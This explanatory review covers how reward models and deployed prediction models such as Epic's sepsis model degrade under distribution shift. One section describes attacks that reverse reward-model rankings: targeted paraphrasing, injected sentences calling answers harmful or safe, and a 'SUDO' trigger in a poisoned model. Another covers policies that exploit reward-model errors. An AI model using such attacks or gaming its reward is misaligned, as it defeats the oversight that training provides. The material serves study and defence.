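P(x) changes when users ask about different things, and P(a, b | x) changes when a different language model writes the responses. P(Y | x, a, b) changes when other people judge the responses or the judges follow new rules. The prompt and the responses are inputs to the reward model, so a change in either is covariate shift. Only a change in the judges or their rules is concept shift in the strict sense. But covariate shift alone can change the reward model's best-fitting weights if the model's form is wrong.

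*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits the covariate shift into a prompt part and a policy part, where the policy is the language model that writes the responses. It measures the shift with the chi-square divergence, which is the average of w² over the source data minus one, where w is the ratio of the new density to the source density. Dividing the number of source cases by the average of w² gives roughly the effective sample size after reweighting. In population A from the running example, w is 1.8 or 0.2 and the average of w² is 1.64, so 1,000 source cases have an effective sample size of about 610.

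The third factor can change even if the same people keep labelling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a change in raters' state affects the reward model and, through it, the trained language model. If training penalises departures from the starting model with strength λ, a shift of Δr in the difference between two rewards multiplies the odds of one response over the other by exp(Δr/λ) in the ideal case. If raters who were evenly split between two styles of answer start choosing the first 55% of the time, the reward difference moves by 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the odds of the first style over the second then rise 7.4-fold. Detecting this change in raters' choices takes about 1,560 pairs of answers in these two styles from each population, so a small test could easily miss it.

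### Translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) provided an early baseline in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on English texts, each with two summaries and a human choice between them. They then machine-translated the texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original human choices as the labels.

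The table shows averages over the three languages. To calculate the calibration error, LeVine and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column shows the probability that their detector, described below, ranks a random translated pair above a random original one.

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detector's ranking |
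|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. Part of the difference arises because the reward model scores two summaries of the same prompt, and the two rewards are then compared. Anything an unfamiliar prompt adds to both rewards cancels in that comparison, but an unfamiliar summary changes only its own reward.

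In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with a chosen probability. Even completely random prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy less than they expected. A model that checked each summary against the original text should do badly when that text is unreadable, so this one was probably scoring summaries mostly on their own features, such as fluency, and making little use of the text.

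When LeVine and colleagues lightly scrambled the summaries, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. Under heavy scrambling, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. Better calibration doesn't show that the model still works, since a model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless.

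The original labels may also stop being correct once the text is altered. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge this for heavily scrambled text, and it could affect the translations too. If machine translation blurs the difference between a good summary and a slightly better one, some of the 6.6 points reflects incorrect labels. Translating only the prompt leaves the summaries intact, so comparing 6.6 with 2.0 may exaggerate how much more the model depends on familiar responses than on familiar prompts.

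The detector uses the energy score, a method from ordinary classification:

S = −log(exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Low rewards give a high score S, which is treated as a sign that the pair is unlike the training data. The score classified single pairs poorly. Even when both prompts and summaries were translated, a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 60% of the other. The score would work much better for testing whole populations. By a standard approximation, a rank test with 80% power needs only about 25 original and 25 translated pairs when the ranking probability is 0.73, and about 75 of each when it is 0.63.

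A rejection from such a test would still be hard to interpret, because S includes the reward model's arbitrary offset for each prompt, and a change in these offsets alone could cause a rejection.

LeVine and colleagues tested performance and inputs but not parameter stability, which could have shown whether the lost accuracy was recoverable. That test would require refitting the last layer on translated pairs and comparing its weights with those from English pairs. If the weights matched, the translated pairs would be harder, as in population A, and refitting would gain nothing. If they differed, the same features would predict preferences differently in another language, and refitting could recover some of the 6.6 points of lost accuracy.

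### Moving between preference datasets

Translating a dataset does not change who judged the responses. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, instead transferred reward models between datasets that different organisations had built for similar purposes, three concerning helpfulness and three concerning harmlessness.

Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this method to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues split each training set in half. They trained a weak teacher with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the original labels of one half, used it to relabel the other half, and trained a student with 8 billion parameters on the new labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model directly on original labels. They ran the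 experiments with two model families, Llama and Qwen, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

The strong models trained on original labels provide the cleanest check of transfer, because their training doesn't involve the weak teacher. The tables give the accuracy of the Llama versions, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

| Helpfulness | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
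|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

| Harmlessness | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The fair comparison is within a column, between a model trained on another dataset and one trained on that column's dataset. On Anthropic Helpful, for example, the model trained on HelpSteer3 is 11.7 points worse than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues report an average gap of 5.22 points over all 24 transfers between datasets in both model families.

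That average combines very different results. The reported accuracies give a gap of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF the gap is negative, because models from the other two datasets beat the local one by 3 to 7 points. The amount of data doesn't explain this, since RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs as PKU-SafeRLHF. With unlimited data, a refitted model should have the lowest loss of its kind on its own population, so the local model must have fallen short of the best fit. Noisy training labels are one possible reason. A transfer check that relied on this local model would underestimate how much a better refit could gain.

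The gains from weak-to-strong training are harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests. When students learned directly from the teacher's labels, they beat their teachers by an average of 1.2 points on the dataset used for training and 2.4 points on other datasets. But the teachers were also much less accurate on those other datasets. The Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 74.0% on that dataset to 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, where its student reached only 54.4%, so both were little better than guessing.

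A gain on the dataset used for training is also a poor predictor of the gain on a particular new dataset. The Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.7 points on UltraFeedback, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. With a different method, called SEAM, the student trained on HelpSteer3 was 15.7 points worse than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but 10 points better on Anthropic Helpful.

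Le and colleagues propose ANCHOR, which penalises the student for moving its internal representations far from the pretrained model's. When tested on a new population, its students scored 5.45 points below strong models trained on that population, compared with 6.37 points below for direct training. Weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points of ANCHOR's shortfall. The remaining 5.22 points also separate strong models trained on the original labels from locally trained ones, so better supervision on the original training population would not remove that gap.

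Pairwise accuracy also may not predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Le and colleagues tested this with four answers per prompt from UltraFeedback. Among directly trained Llama students, the one from Anthropic Helpful ranked slightly more pairs correctly than the one from HelpSteer3 (70.3% against 69.6%), but it picked the best answer slightly less often (44.2% against 45.2%). Differences this small could be due to chance. Across methods, the two measures mostly rose together.

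Le and colleagues warn that their experiment can't identify the cause of the losses, because prompts, responses and annotation rules all changed together. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (word pieces) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's labels are people's choices between two responses, HelpSteer3's are graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's are ratings from GPT-4.

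The study tested performance but only described the inputs. Its published figures still allow a crude test of whether a reward model's parameters are the same in both datasets. The preferred response is the longer one in 43% of pairs in Anthropic Harmless and 34% in RAIL. If a reward model's only feature is which response is longer, its weight is the log-odds of that share, which is −0.28 in the first dataset and −0.66 in the second. Even if the shares come only from the test sets, which have 2,298 and 973 pairs, the Wald statistic is about 23, far above the critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects equal weights. This calculation assumes the pairs are independent, and labels clustered by annotator would reduce the statistic. The weights could differ because RAIL's rules may penalise length more heavily, or because its longer responses may more often be the harmful ones.

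A fuller test would use many frozen features. Le and colleagues came close when they froze the representations of several reward models and fitted a linear classifier to HelpSteer3's labels. Fitting the same classifier to Anthropic Helpful would give the second set of weights needed for a Wald test. A test of whether the two sets are proportional would allow for one group of judges being noisier. Neither test could separate the three sources of shift in these datasets. That would require a crossed design, such as having judges who follow RAIL's rules label pairs from Anthropic Harmless. The prompts and responses would be identical, so any change in the weights would have to come from the judges or their rules.

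### Edits that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses much smaller changes, which are meant to preserve the meaning of the text but make a reward model reverse its ranking. It tries three kinds of edit:

- Paraphrase: find the five tokens in each response that most affect the reward, have GPT-4o reword them, and repeat up to 15 times until the ranking reverses.
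- Pattern injection: add a sentence to the better response warning that it may be harmful, and add a sentence to the worse one calling it helpful and safe.
- Backdoor: insert the word "SUDO" into the prompt. This works on a reward model whose makers poisoned 10% of its training examples so that the word would reverse its preferences.

The study assumes that people's preferences stay the same, so all three edits count as covariate shift. The assumption is weakest for pattern injection, because a warning that an answer is unsafe might also influence a human judge.

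On harmlessness data from Anthropic, paraphrasing reversed between 31% and 53% of the rankings that were initially correct, depending on the reward model. Pattern injection reversed between 27% and 76%, and the backdoor reversed 93% in the poisoned model. The first two ranges come from a deliberate search for edits that reverse rankings, so ordinary rewording would presumably reverse fewer.

The study's detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Here, it computes 16,384 features from the reward model's twelfth layer. The detector averages each feature over each of the two responses in a pair, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and passes the differences to a small classifier. The classifier learns from examples to distinguish unedited pairs from pairs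 in which an edit has reversed the ranking.

The study tested the detector on warnings and endorsements with new wording, and on paraphrases by Claude instead of GPT-4o, to check whether it had only learned the style of its examples. The table gives the results for one Llama-based reward model. "Ranking" is the probability that the detector scores a random edited pair higher than a random unedited one.

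| Edits | Accuracy with autoencoder features | Ranking with autoencoder features | Accuracy with raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, familiar wording | 93.9% | 0.98 | 68.9% |
| Injection, new wording | 83.1% | 0.98 | 54.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 94.6% | 0.99 | 50.9% |
| Paraphrase by Claude | 72.5% | 0.90 | 53.5% |

With the new injections, the detector still ranked edited pairs above unedited ones almost perfectly, but its threshold was wrong. A developer could correct the threshold only with examples of the new edits. With Claude's paraphrases, the ranking got worse too. An accuracy of 72.5% would be too low for practical use if edits are rare. If 1% of pairs were edited and the detector were equally accurate on edited and unedited pairs, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. Both new variants belong to families of edits the detector had learned from, and the paper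 leaves entirely new families to later work.

The advantage over raw activations may be overstated. In a supplementary comparison, a classifier using a compressed version of the raw activations was right on 34.5% of backdoor cases, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The random split between training and test data could cause this. If the original version of a pair is in the training data and its edited version is in the test data, a classifier that has memorised the original will give the edited version the wrong label.

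This detector tests inputs, one pair at a time. A parameter-stability test would need labels and all the edited pairs, including those whose ranking didn't reverse. The source model is wrong on every reversed pair by construction, so a test on those alone would almost certainly reject stability. Fitting the weights to all the edited pairs could show which features the edits exploit. If features that respond to warnings and praise lost their weight, for example, refitting on edited pairs would be a sensible repair.

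### The shift that training causes

Training a language model against a reward model causes an unintended shift, because the policy moves towards responses with high rewards, including styles, lengths and loopholes that were rare in the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference in how well the reward model predicts preferences before and after this shift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the shift depends on the policy's choices, which determine where the reward model has to extrapolate.

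The errors that matter are therefore not a random sample of the reward model's errors. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high rewards to responses containing apologies. This error might barely affect accuracy on ordinary pairs, but during training it rewards the policy for apologising more often. In the same paper, the policy's internal activations differed between responses that exploited the reward model and normal responses. A test on inputs could use this difference, but someone would first have to identify examples of exploitation.

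Best-of-n sampling shows how large the shift can be. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy, a common measure of this shift, is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. The average squared density ratio is n²/(2n − 1). For n = 16 that is 8.3, so 1,000 responses from the initial policy have an effective sample size of about 120 after reweighting. For n = 1,000 the effective sample size is about two, which leaves almost no data for the reweighting that corrected the error estimate in population A.

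Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes when a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' responses with the gold model. The gold model and the source of prompts stayed the same, so only the responses shifted.

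The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α controls the early gains and β controls how quickly they run out. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value of d, which is four times the divergence at the peak. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000.

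More preference data gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once didn't help. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, so a limit that is safe for one method may not be right for the other. In these experiments, a penalty on divergence had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

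Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

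The most recent measurements come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and they collected up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The fit explains 97% to 99% of the variation, and it holds with noisy labels and for different ways of optimising the policy.

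The explanation treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves by K nats can then raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is about σ√(2 log(2M)) above average, which gives the other limit. This limit assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses, although developers use reward models because they generalise to new responses. The close fit suggests that the simplification introduces little error in this setting.

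If the law holds, collecting ten times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 30,000) raises the attainable gain by only about 11% and justifies only 2.3 more nats of divergence. The law levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall because its theory describes the best gain that the data and divergence allow, and a policy that keeps optimizing a faulty proxy can do worse than that.

### What a rising average reward can mean

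The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. Optimisation selects responses with a high proxy reward, so it tends to raise both parts. If the parts are independent and normal, each with variance 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average proxy reward of 2.5, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. If the true reward instead has variance 0.5 and the error 1.5, the average proxy reward is still 2.5, but only 0.62 of it is true reward. The proxy rewards have the same distribution in both cases, however many responses are sampled, so no test on them alone can distinguish the two cases.

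In this simple model the true reward never falls, because a fixed share of every increase in proxy reward is real. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so they conclude that either the errors violate these assumptions or something else is involved, such as a relation between proxy and gold reward that no longer holds at high rewards.

A few labels can reveal the problem. Suppose the proxy scores the optimised policy's responses 2.5 higher than the initial ones, but the true difference is 1.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the proxy's scores imply that judges will prefer the new responses 92% of the time, but the true rate is 78%. If the differences are the same for every pair, about 35 labelled pairs are enough to detect this discrepancy with 80% power. A developer can repeat the check during training, provided they correct for repeated testing.

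Both gold-model studies measured performance with a fixed gold model. A parameter-stability test on their data could have shown why the proxies failed. The researchers would use the gold model to label pairs of responses from the optimised policy, then refit the proxy's last layer to those labels. Gao and colleagues' labels contain no noise, because the response with the higher gold score is always marked as preferred. The overall scale of the weights therefore means little, and the test should check whether the old and new weights are proportional. Because the gold model is fixed, a change in relative weights would mean that the proxy's form was wrong and that the new responses had exposed the error. If the refitted weights ranked the new responses well, fresh preference pairs would repair the proxy. If they ranked them no better than the old weights did, the features would lack something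 that affects the gold model's scores, and the researchers would have to retrain the whole network.

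## Evidence from systems in use

In experiments, researchers know what they have changed, but once a model is in use, nobody knows for certain whether or when the population changed. An analyst therefore has to infer from the record whether an alarm was correct and what caused it.

### Credit-card defaults from 2003 to 2008

Zhang and colleagues tested their score-vector chart, which tracks a running average of score vectors, on 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company. Of these customers, 3,536 (1.8%) defaulted within nine months of opening the account. A logistic regression and a neural network with 50 hidden units predicted these defaults from ten inputs, such as credit scores, balances and recent credit inquiries. The researchers trained both models on data from 2003 to 2005, set the alarm limits with data from 2006, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008. Because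 defaults are rare, they counted each one 7.5 times in the fit and in the charts.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues charted the error rate with the same smoothing constant, λ = 0.001. With the logistic regression, the score-vector chart signalled steadily from about March 2007 and the error-rate chart from about January 2008. The neural network gave similar results. American share prices fell by more than half between the end of 2007 and March 2009, so Zhang and colleagues describe the score-vector chart's first alarm as a warning nine months before the crash.

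The crash is weak evidence that the alarm was right. Share prices don't show when the relation between customers' details and defaults changed, and Zhang and colleagues say that the mortgage crisis had been building for some time. A better check would be to refit the model on recent customers in early 2007 and see whether it predicted later defaults better than the old model.

The date of the alarm is also imprecise. In the chart for the intercept alone, after decoupling, the average stayed above its centre line from about June 2006. The drift was therefore already under way for about half of 2006, the year used to set the alarm limits. Drift in that period widens the range of values treated as normal, which raises the limit and delays the alarm. At the average arrival rate, 2006 had about 35,000 customers, or only 35 separate windows of 1,000. Each window contains about 18 defaults, so chance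 alone moves the chart a good deal. A different λ could have shifted either alarm, and the best λ for one chart may not be the best for the other.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the rising intercept to mean that customers with the same details had become more likely to default, but this diagnosis is also open to question. They report no apparent drift in the intercept's chart before decoupling, which tracks the gap between actual and predicted defaults. That gap should have widened if everyone's risk had risen together. The risk may instead have risen for some customers and fallen for others, as in population C, where the intercept's component of the score vector stays at zero. The decoupled charts also show a falling weight on a risk score from an older model, which fits this explanation.

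A chart of log loss would have been a stronger comparison than the error-rate chart, because log loss depends on the predicted probabilities and would respond more to a rise in defaults. Zhang and colleagues chose the classification threshold so that the model would be right about equally often for defaulters and for everyone else. Suppose it is wrong about 30% of each group. If defaults then double from 1.5% to 3% of customers and nothing else changes, the error rate stays at 30%. Even if each missed default counts as 7.5 errors, the average loss rises by only 9%.

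This evidence comes from one company in one crisis, and the crisis was already over when the researchers chose the periods and settings. It shows that a score-vector chart can respond earlier than an error-rate chart on real data, as the mathematics predicts. It doesn't show that a ten-month lead is typical, or how often such a chart would signal in uneventful years.

### Labels that arrive late or never

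The credit-card customers entered the record when their outcome became known, which was the day of the default for those who defaulted and nine months after opening the account for the rest. The charts therefore used only information the company could have had at the time. However, the customers without defaults who entered in March 2007 had opened their accounts around June 2006, and the company had issued cards for another nine months since then.

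This way of dating customers can also create the appearance of drift where there is none. Suppose the company begins to open 20% more accounts a day and the applicants are no riskier than before. Defaults on the additional accounts start to enter the record straight away, but the customers who don't default enter only after nine months. The share of defaulters among new entries therefore rises from 1.8% to 2.15% by the end of the nine months, then falls back. The company can avoid this by grouping accounts by the month they were opened and comparing the groups, but it then has to wait nine months for each group to be complete.

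Some labels are never observed. For example, a lender's repayment records cover only its customers, so they can't show whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

If the company decides using only the model's inputs, labels are distributed the same way among accepted applicants as among all applicants with the same inputs. But the company gets no labels for the kinds of applicant it always rejects, so it can't detect a change in their behaviour. It could get some labels by accepting a small random sample of these applicants, but it would make some bad loans.

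If the company also uses information that the model lacks, a change in its lending policy can look like concept shift. Suppose that, among applicants with identical inputs, half have steady jobs and default 2% of the time, while the other half don't and default 10% of the time. If the company accepts them all, 6% default. If loan officers start asking about jobs and reject the second half, the default rate among customers with those inputs drops to 2%. A parameter test on customers would correctly reject equality, although the applicants have not changed.

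### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals face similar problems with their labels. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version, a logistic regression with fixed coefficients.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The area under the curve, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan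 Medicine patients*.

Part of the gap may come from the labels, so the gap alone doesn't show that the Michigan patients differed from those Epic used to fit the model. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan researchers considered this imprecise and used a clinical definition, as one of them explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Results from later tests of the same version elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

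Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. To compare the systems, they set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows the results.

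| Health system | Encounters | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Area under the curve | Threshold (0–100) | Alerted patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 54,420 | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model worked best where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and the researchers suggest that sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. If so, this difference is like the one between the source and population A, and refitting would not remove it. Each system had already tuned its own copy of the model on local patients, so the results come from four versions of the model, each tested on a different population. They still show that a threshold suited to one hospital can be badly wrong in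 another, even after local tuning.

The figures in the table count each encounter once. If every prediction made during a stay is counted instead, the area under the curve falls from 0.82 to 0.72 in Michigan and from 0.90 to 0.76 at Emory. These drops are about as large as the gap between Epic's figures for the first version and the Michigan result, so a transfer check has to count cases the same way in both populations.

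The results leave out some patients. The second version gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, the share of sepsis cases that the model caught falls from 60% to 42% in Michigan and from 60% to 54% at Emory.

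### What hospitals monitor

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found plans for monitoring after release for only 9% of the medical AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. American and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026).

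When hospitals do monitor a model, the usual measures can be hard to interpret. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that for a model used across the American Veterans Health Administration, the share of alerts that were correct fell over time and false alarms became more common. Either a change in the model's parameters or a drop in how often the outcome occurs could cause this. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If the outcome falls from 10% to 5% of patients, the share of correct alerts drops from 40% to 24%, even though the model catches cases and wrongly flags other patients at the same rates as before. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) names changes in patients and in outcome frequency as the two main causes of such drift.

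The area under the curve has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same when the parameters change. In the running example, it is 0.854 in both the source and population B. *Validation is not enough* (2026), which follows clinical models over time, therefore also tracks their calibration intercept and slope. To compute these, an analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's predicted log-odds. The intercept should be 0 and the slope 1. In population B the intercept rises to 0.81, and in population C the slope falls to 0.35. Testing whether these two numbers have changed is a parameter-stability test. It needs only the model's outputs and the labels, so a hospital can run it without access to the model's internals.

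The same study tracks missing and delayed inputs. If a laboratory starts reporting a result two hours later, the model's performance may fall even though the patients and the disease have not changed. The remedy is to repair the data supply.

### When an alert changes the outcome

A clinical model is supposed to change what happens to patients, and those changes distort the labels used to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a model can appear to get worse because doctors act on its alerts and prevent the outcomes it predicts.

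Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors respond to the alerts by treating every flagged patient, which prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The table compares the model's true performance with the performance the hospital observes.

| Measure | Without treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes that the model flagged | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
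| Flagged patients with a bad outcome | 40% | 20% |
| Unflagged patients without a bad outcome | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Error rate | 8% | 10% |

If alerts led to treatment that always prevented the bad outcome, every alert would look like a false alarm. Ansari and colleagues simulated alerts that raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. The apparent share of bad outcomes flagged was off by about 40% of its true value, and the apparent share of correct alerts was off by about 65%.

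A parameter test would also signal a change, and in a sense it would be right, because patients' details now relate differently to their outcomes. But refitting the model could do harm. In the example, a refitted model would assign flagged patients a 20% risk instead of 40%. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30%, it would stop flagging these patients, doctors might stop treating them, and the outcomes that treatment had prevented would return.

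Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt both, so it can help create the label that makes it look correct. Untreated sepsis received no label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, and note that the overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level. That is somewhat reassuring, but the rate could stay the same while alerts changed which patients received the label, just as the share of positive labels stays the same in population C.

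Ansari and colleagues discuss several ways of separating the model's performance from the effect of treatment:

- The hospital can withhold the alerts for a random sample of patients. This gives unbiased estimates, but it is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. It also needs many patients. If 3.3% of encounters involve sepsis, as in the 2026 study, and the hospital withholds 5% of alerts, it takes about 176,000 encounters per period to collect the 290 cases needed to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 70%.
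- The hospital can track patients' outcomes directly. But outcomes also depend on the season, on how well the treatment works and on whether doctors trust the alerts.
- The developer can add treatment to the model's inputs. This works only if the model includes everything that affects both treatment and outcome. Otherwise it can make matters worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.
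- The analyst can estimate how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and add them back, which is the method that Ansari and colleagues propose.

For the last method, let c be the number of outcomes prevented per patient, which is 20/1,000 = 0.02 in the example. If the model affects outcomes only through its alerts, then

true share of correct alerts = observed share + c / (share of patients flagged).

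This gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, the correct value. To find c, the analyst multiplies the share of patients treated by the average benefit per treated patient, before and after the model is introduced, and takes the difference. An error in the estimated benefit makes the result wrong too. If the analyst believes that the treatment helps 10% of treated patients when it actually helps 20%, the formula gives 30% instead of 40%.

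The method recovered the true values in simulations, but it hasn't yet been tested on the harder problem of estimating the benefit from hospital records, where sicker patients receive more treatment. It also assumes one prediction per patient or encounter, so in its current form it doesn't apply to the Epic model, which updates its score every 15 minutes.

Score-based monitoring is also affected when treatment distorts the labels. Ansari and colleagues describe a procedure by Feng and others that sums score vectors while accounting for treatment. In simulations, the procedure became less effective as doctors trusted the model more, which is when treatment distorts the labels most.

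### When the provider changes the model

Hospitals often use models from other companies, and many software developers send their cases to a model that runs on its provider's computers. If the provider changes the model, its scores and error rate can change while the population stays the same. An analyst who assumes the model is fixed will then look for the cause in the population.

The change from the first to the second version of the Epic model illustrates how large this effect can be. Epic announced the change, and the four health systems kept the first version running in the background after they switched, so both versions scored the same patients. The area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. A hospital that had recorded only "the sepsis score", without its version, would have seen performance jump with no change in its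 patients to explain it.

Some of that improvement may come from the labels. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that Epic trained the second version on the same clinical definition of sepsis that the 2026 study used. The second version also triggered the alerts during the study, while the first version ran silently, so any labels that the alerts helped create would have favoured the second version.

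Unannounced changes are harder to trace, but a developer can check for them with little effort by storing a few hundred raw inputs with their original scores and regularly rescoring them. The population can't affect the result, because the inputs are fixed. If the scores normally repeat exactly, a single different score shows that something in the model or its processing has changed. If they vary from run to run, the developer can score the inputs repeatedly and compare the earlier and later scores with a two-sample test. For a reward model, the developer compares the differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

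This check needs no labels and distinguishes between two explanations that a performance chart does not separate. Hospitals and regulators could also make more use of version numbers. *From model failure to system harm* observes that records of software updates are often poorly linked to records of later problems.

### How users' prompts change

The prompts that language models receive change as people learn to use them and new groups of users arrive. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this change using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided 479,000 opening prompts in English, with the model's responses, by time, type of user and place. They defined the types of user by when someone first appeared in the data and how many prompts they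 sent per day.

The researchers then tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts and responses from one part of the data and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with a copy of the same base model tuned on data from the test population, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better response. This is a transfer check with a refitted model for comparison. The prompts and tuning responses come from real use, but the researchers tuned the models only for the study.

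Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift in prompts with MAUVE, which compares how two collections of text are spread over clusters of similar texts. A value near 1 means the collections are alike, and a value near 0 means they barely overlap. Random samples from the whole dataset scored 0.96. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Difference between tuning and test prompts | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won | Ties |
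|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
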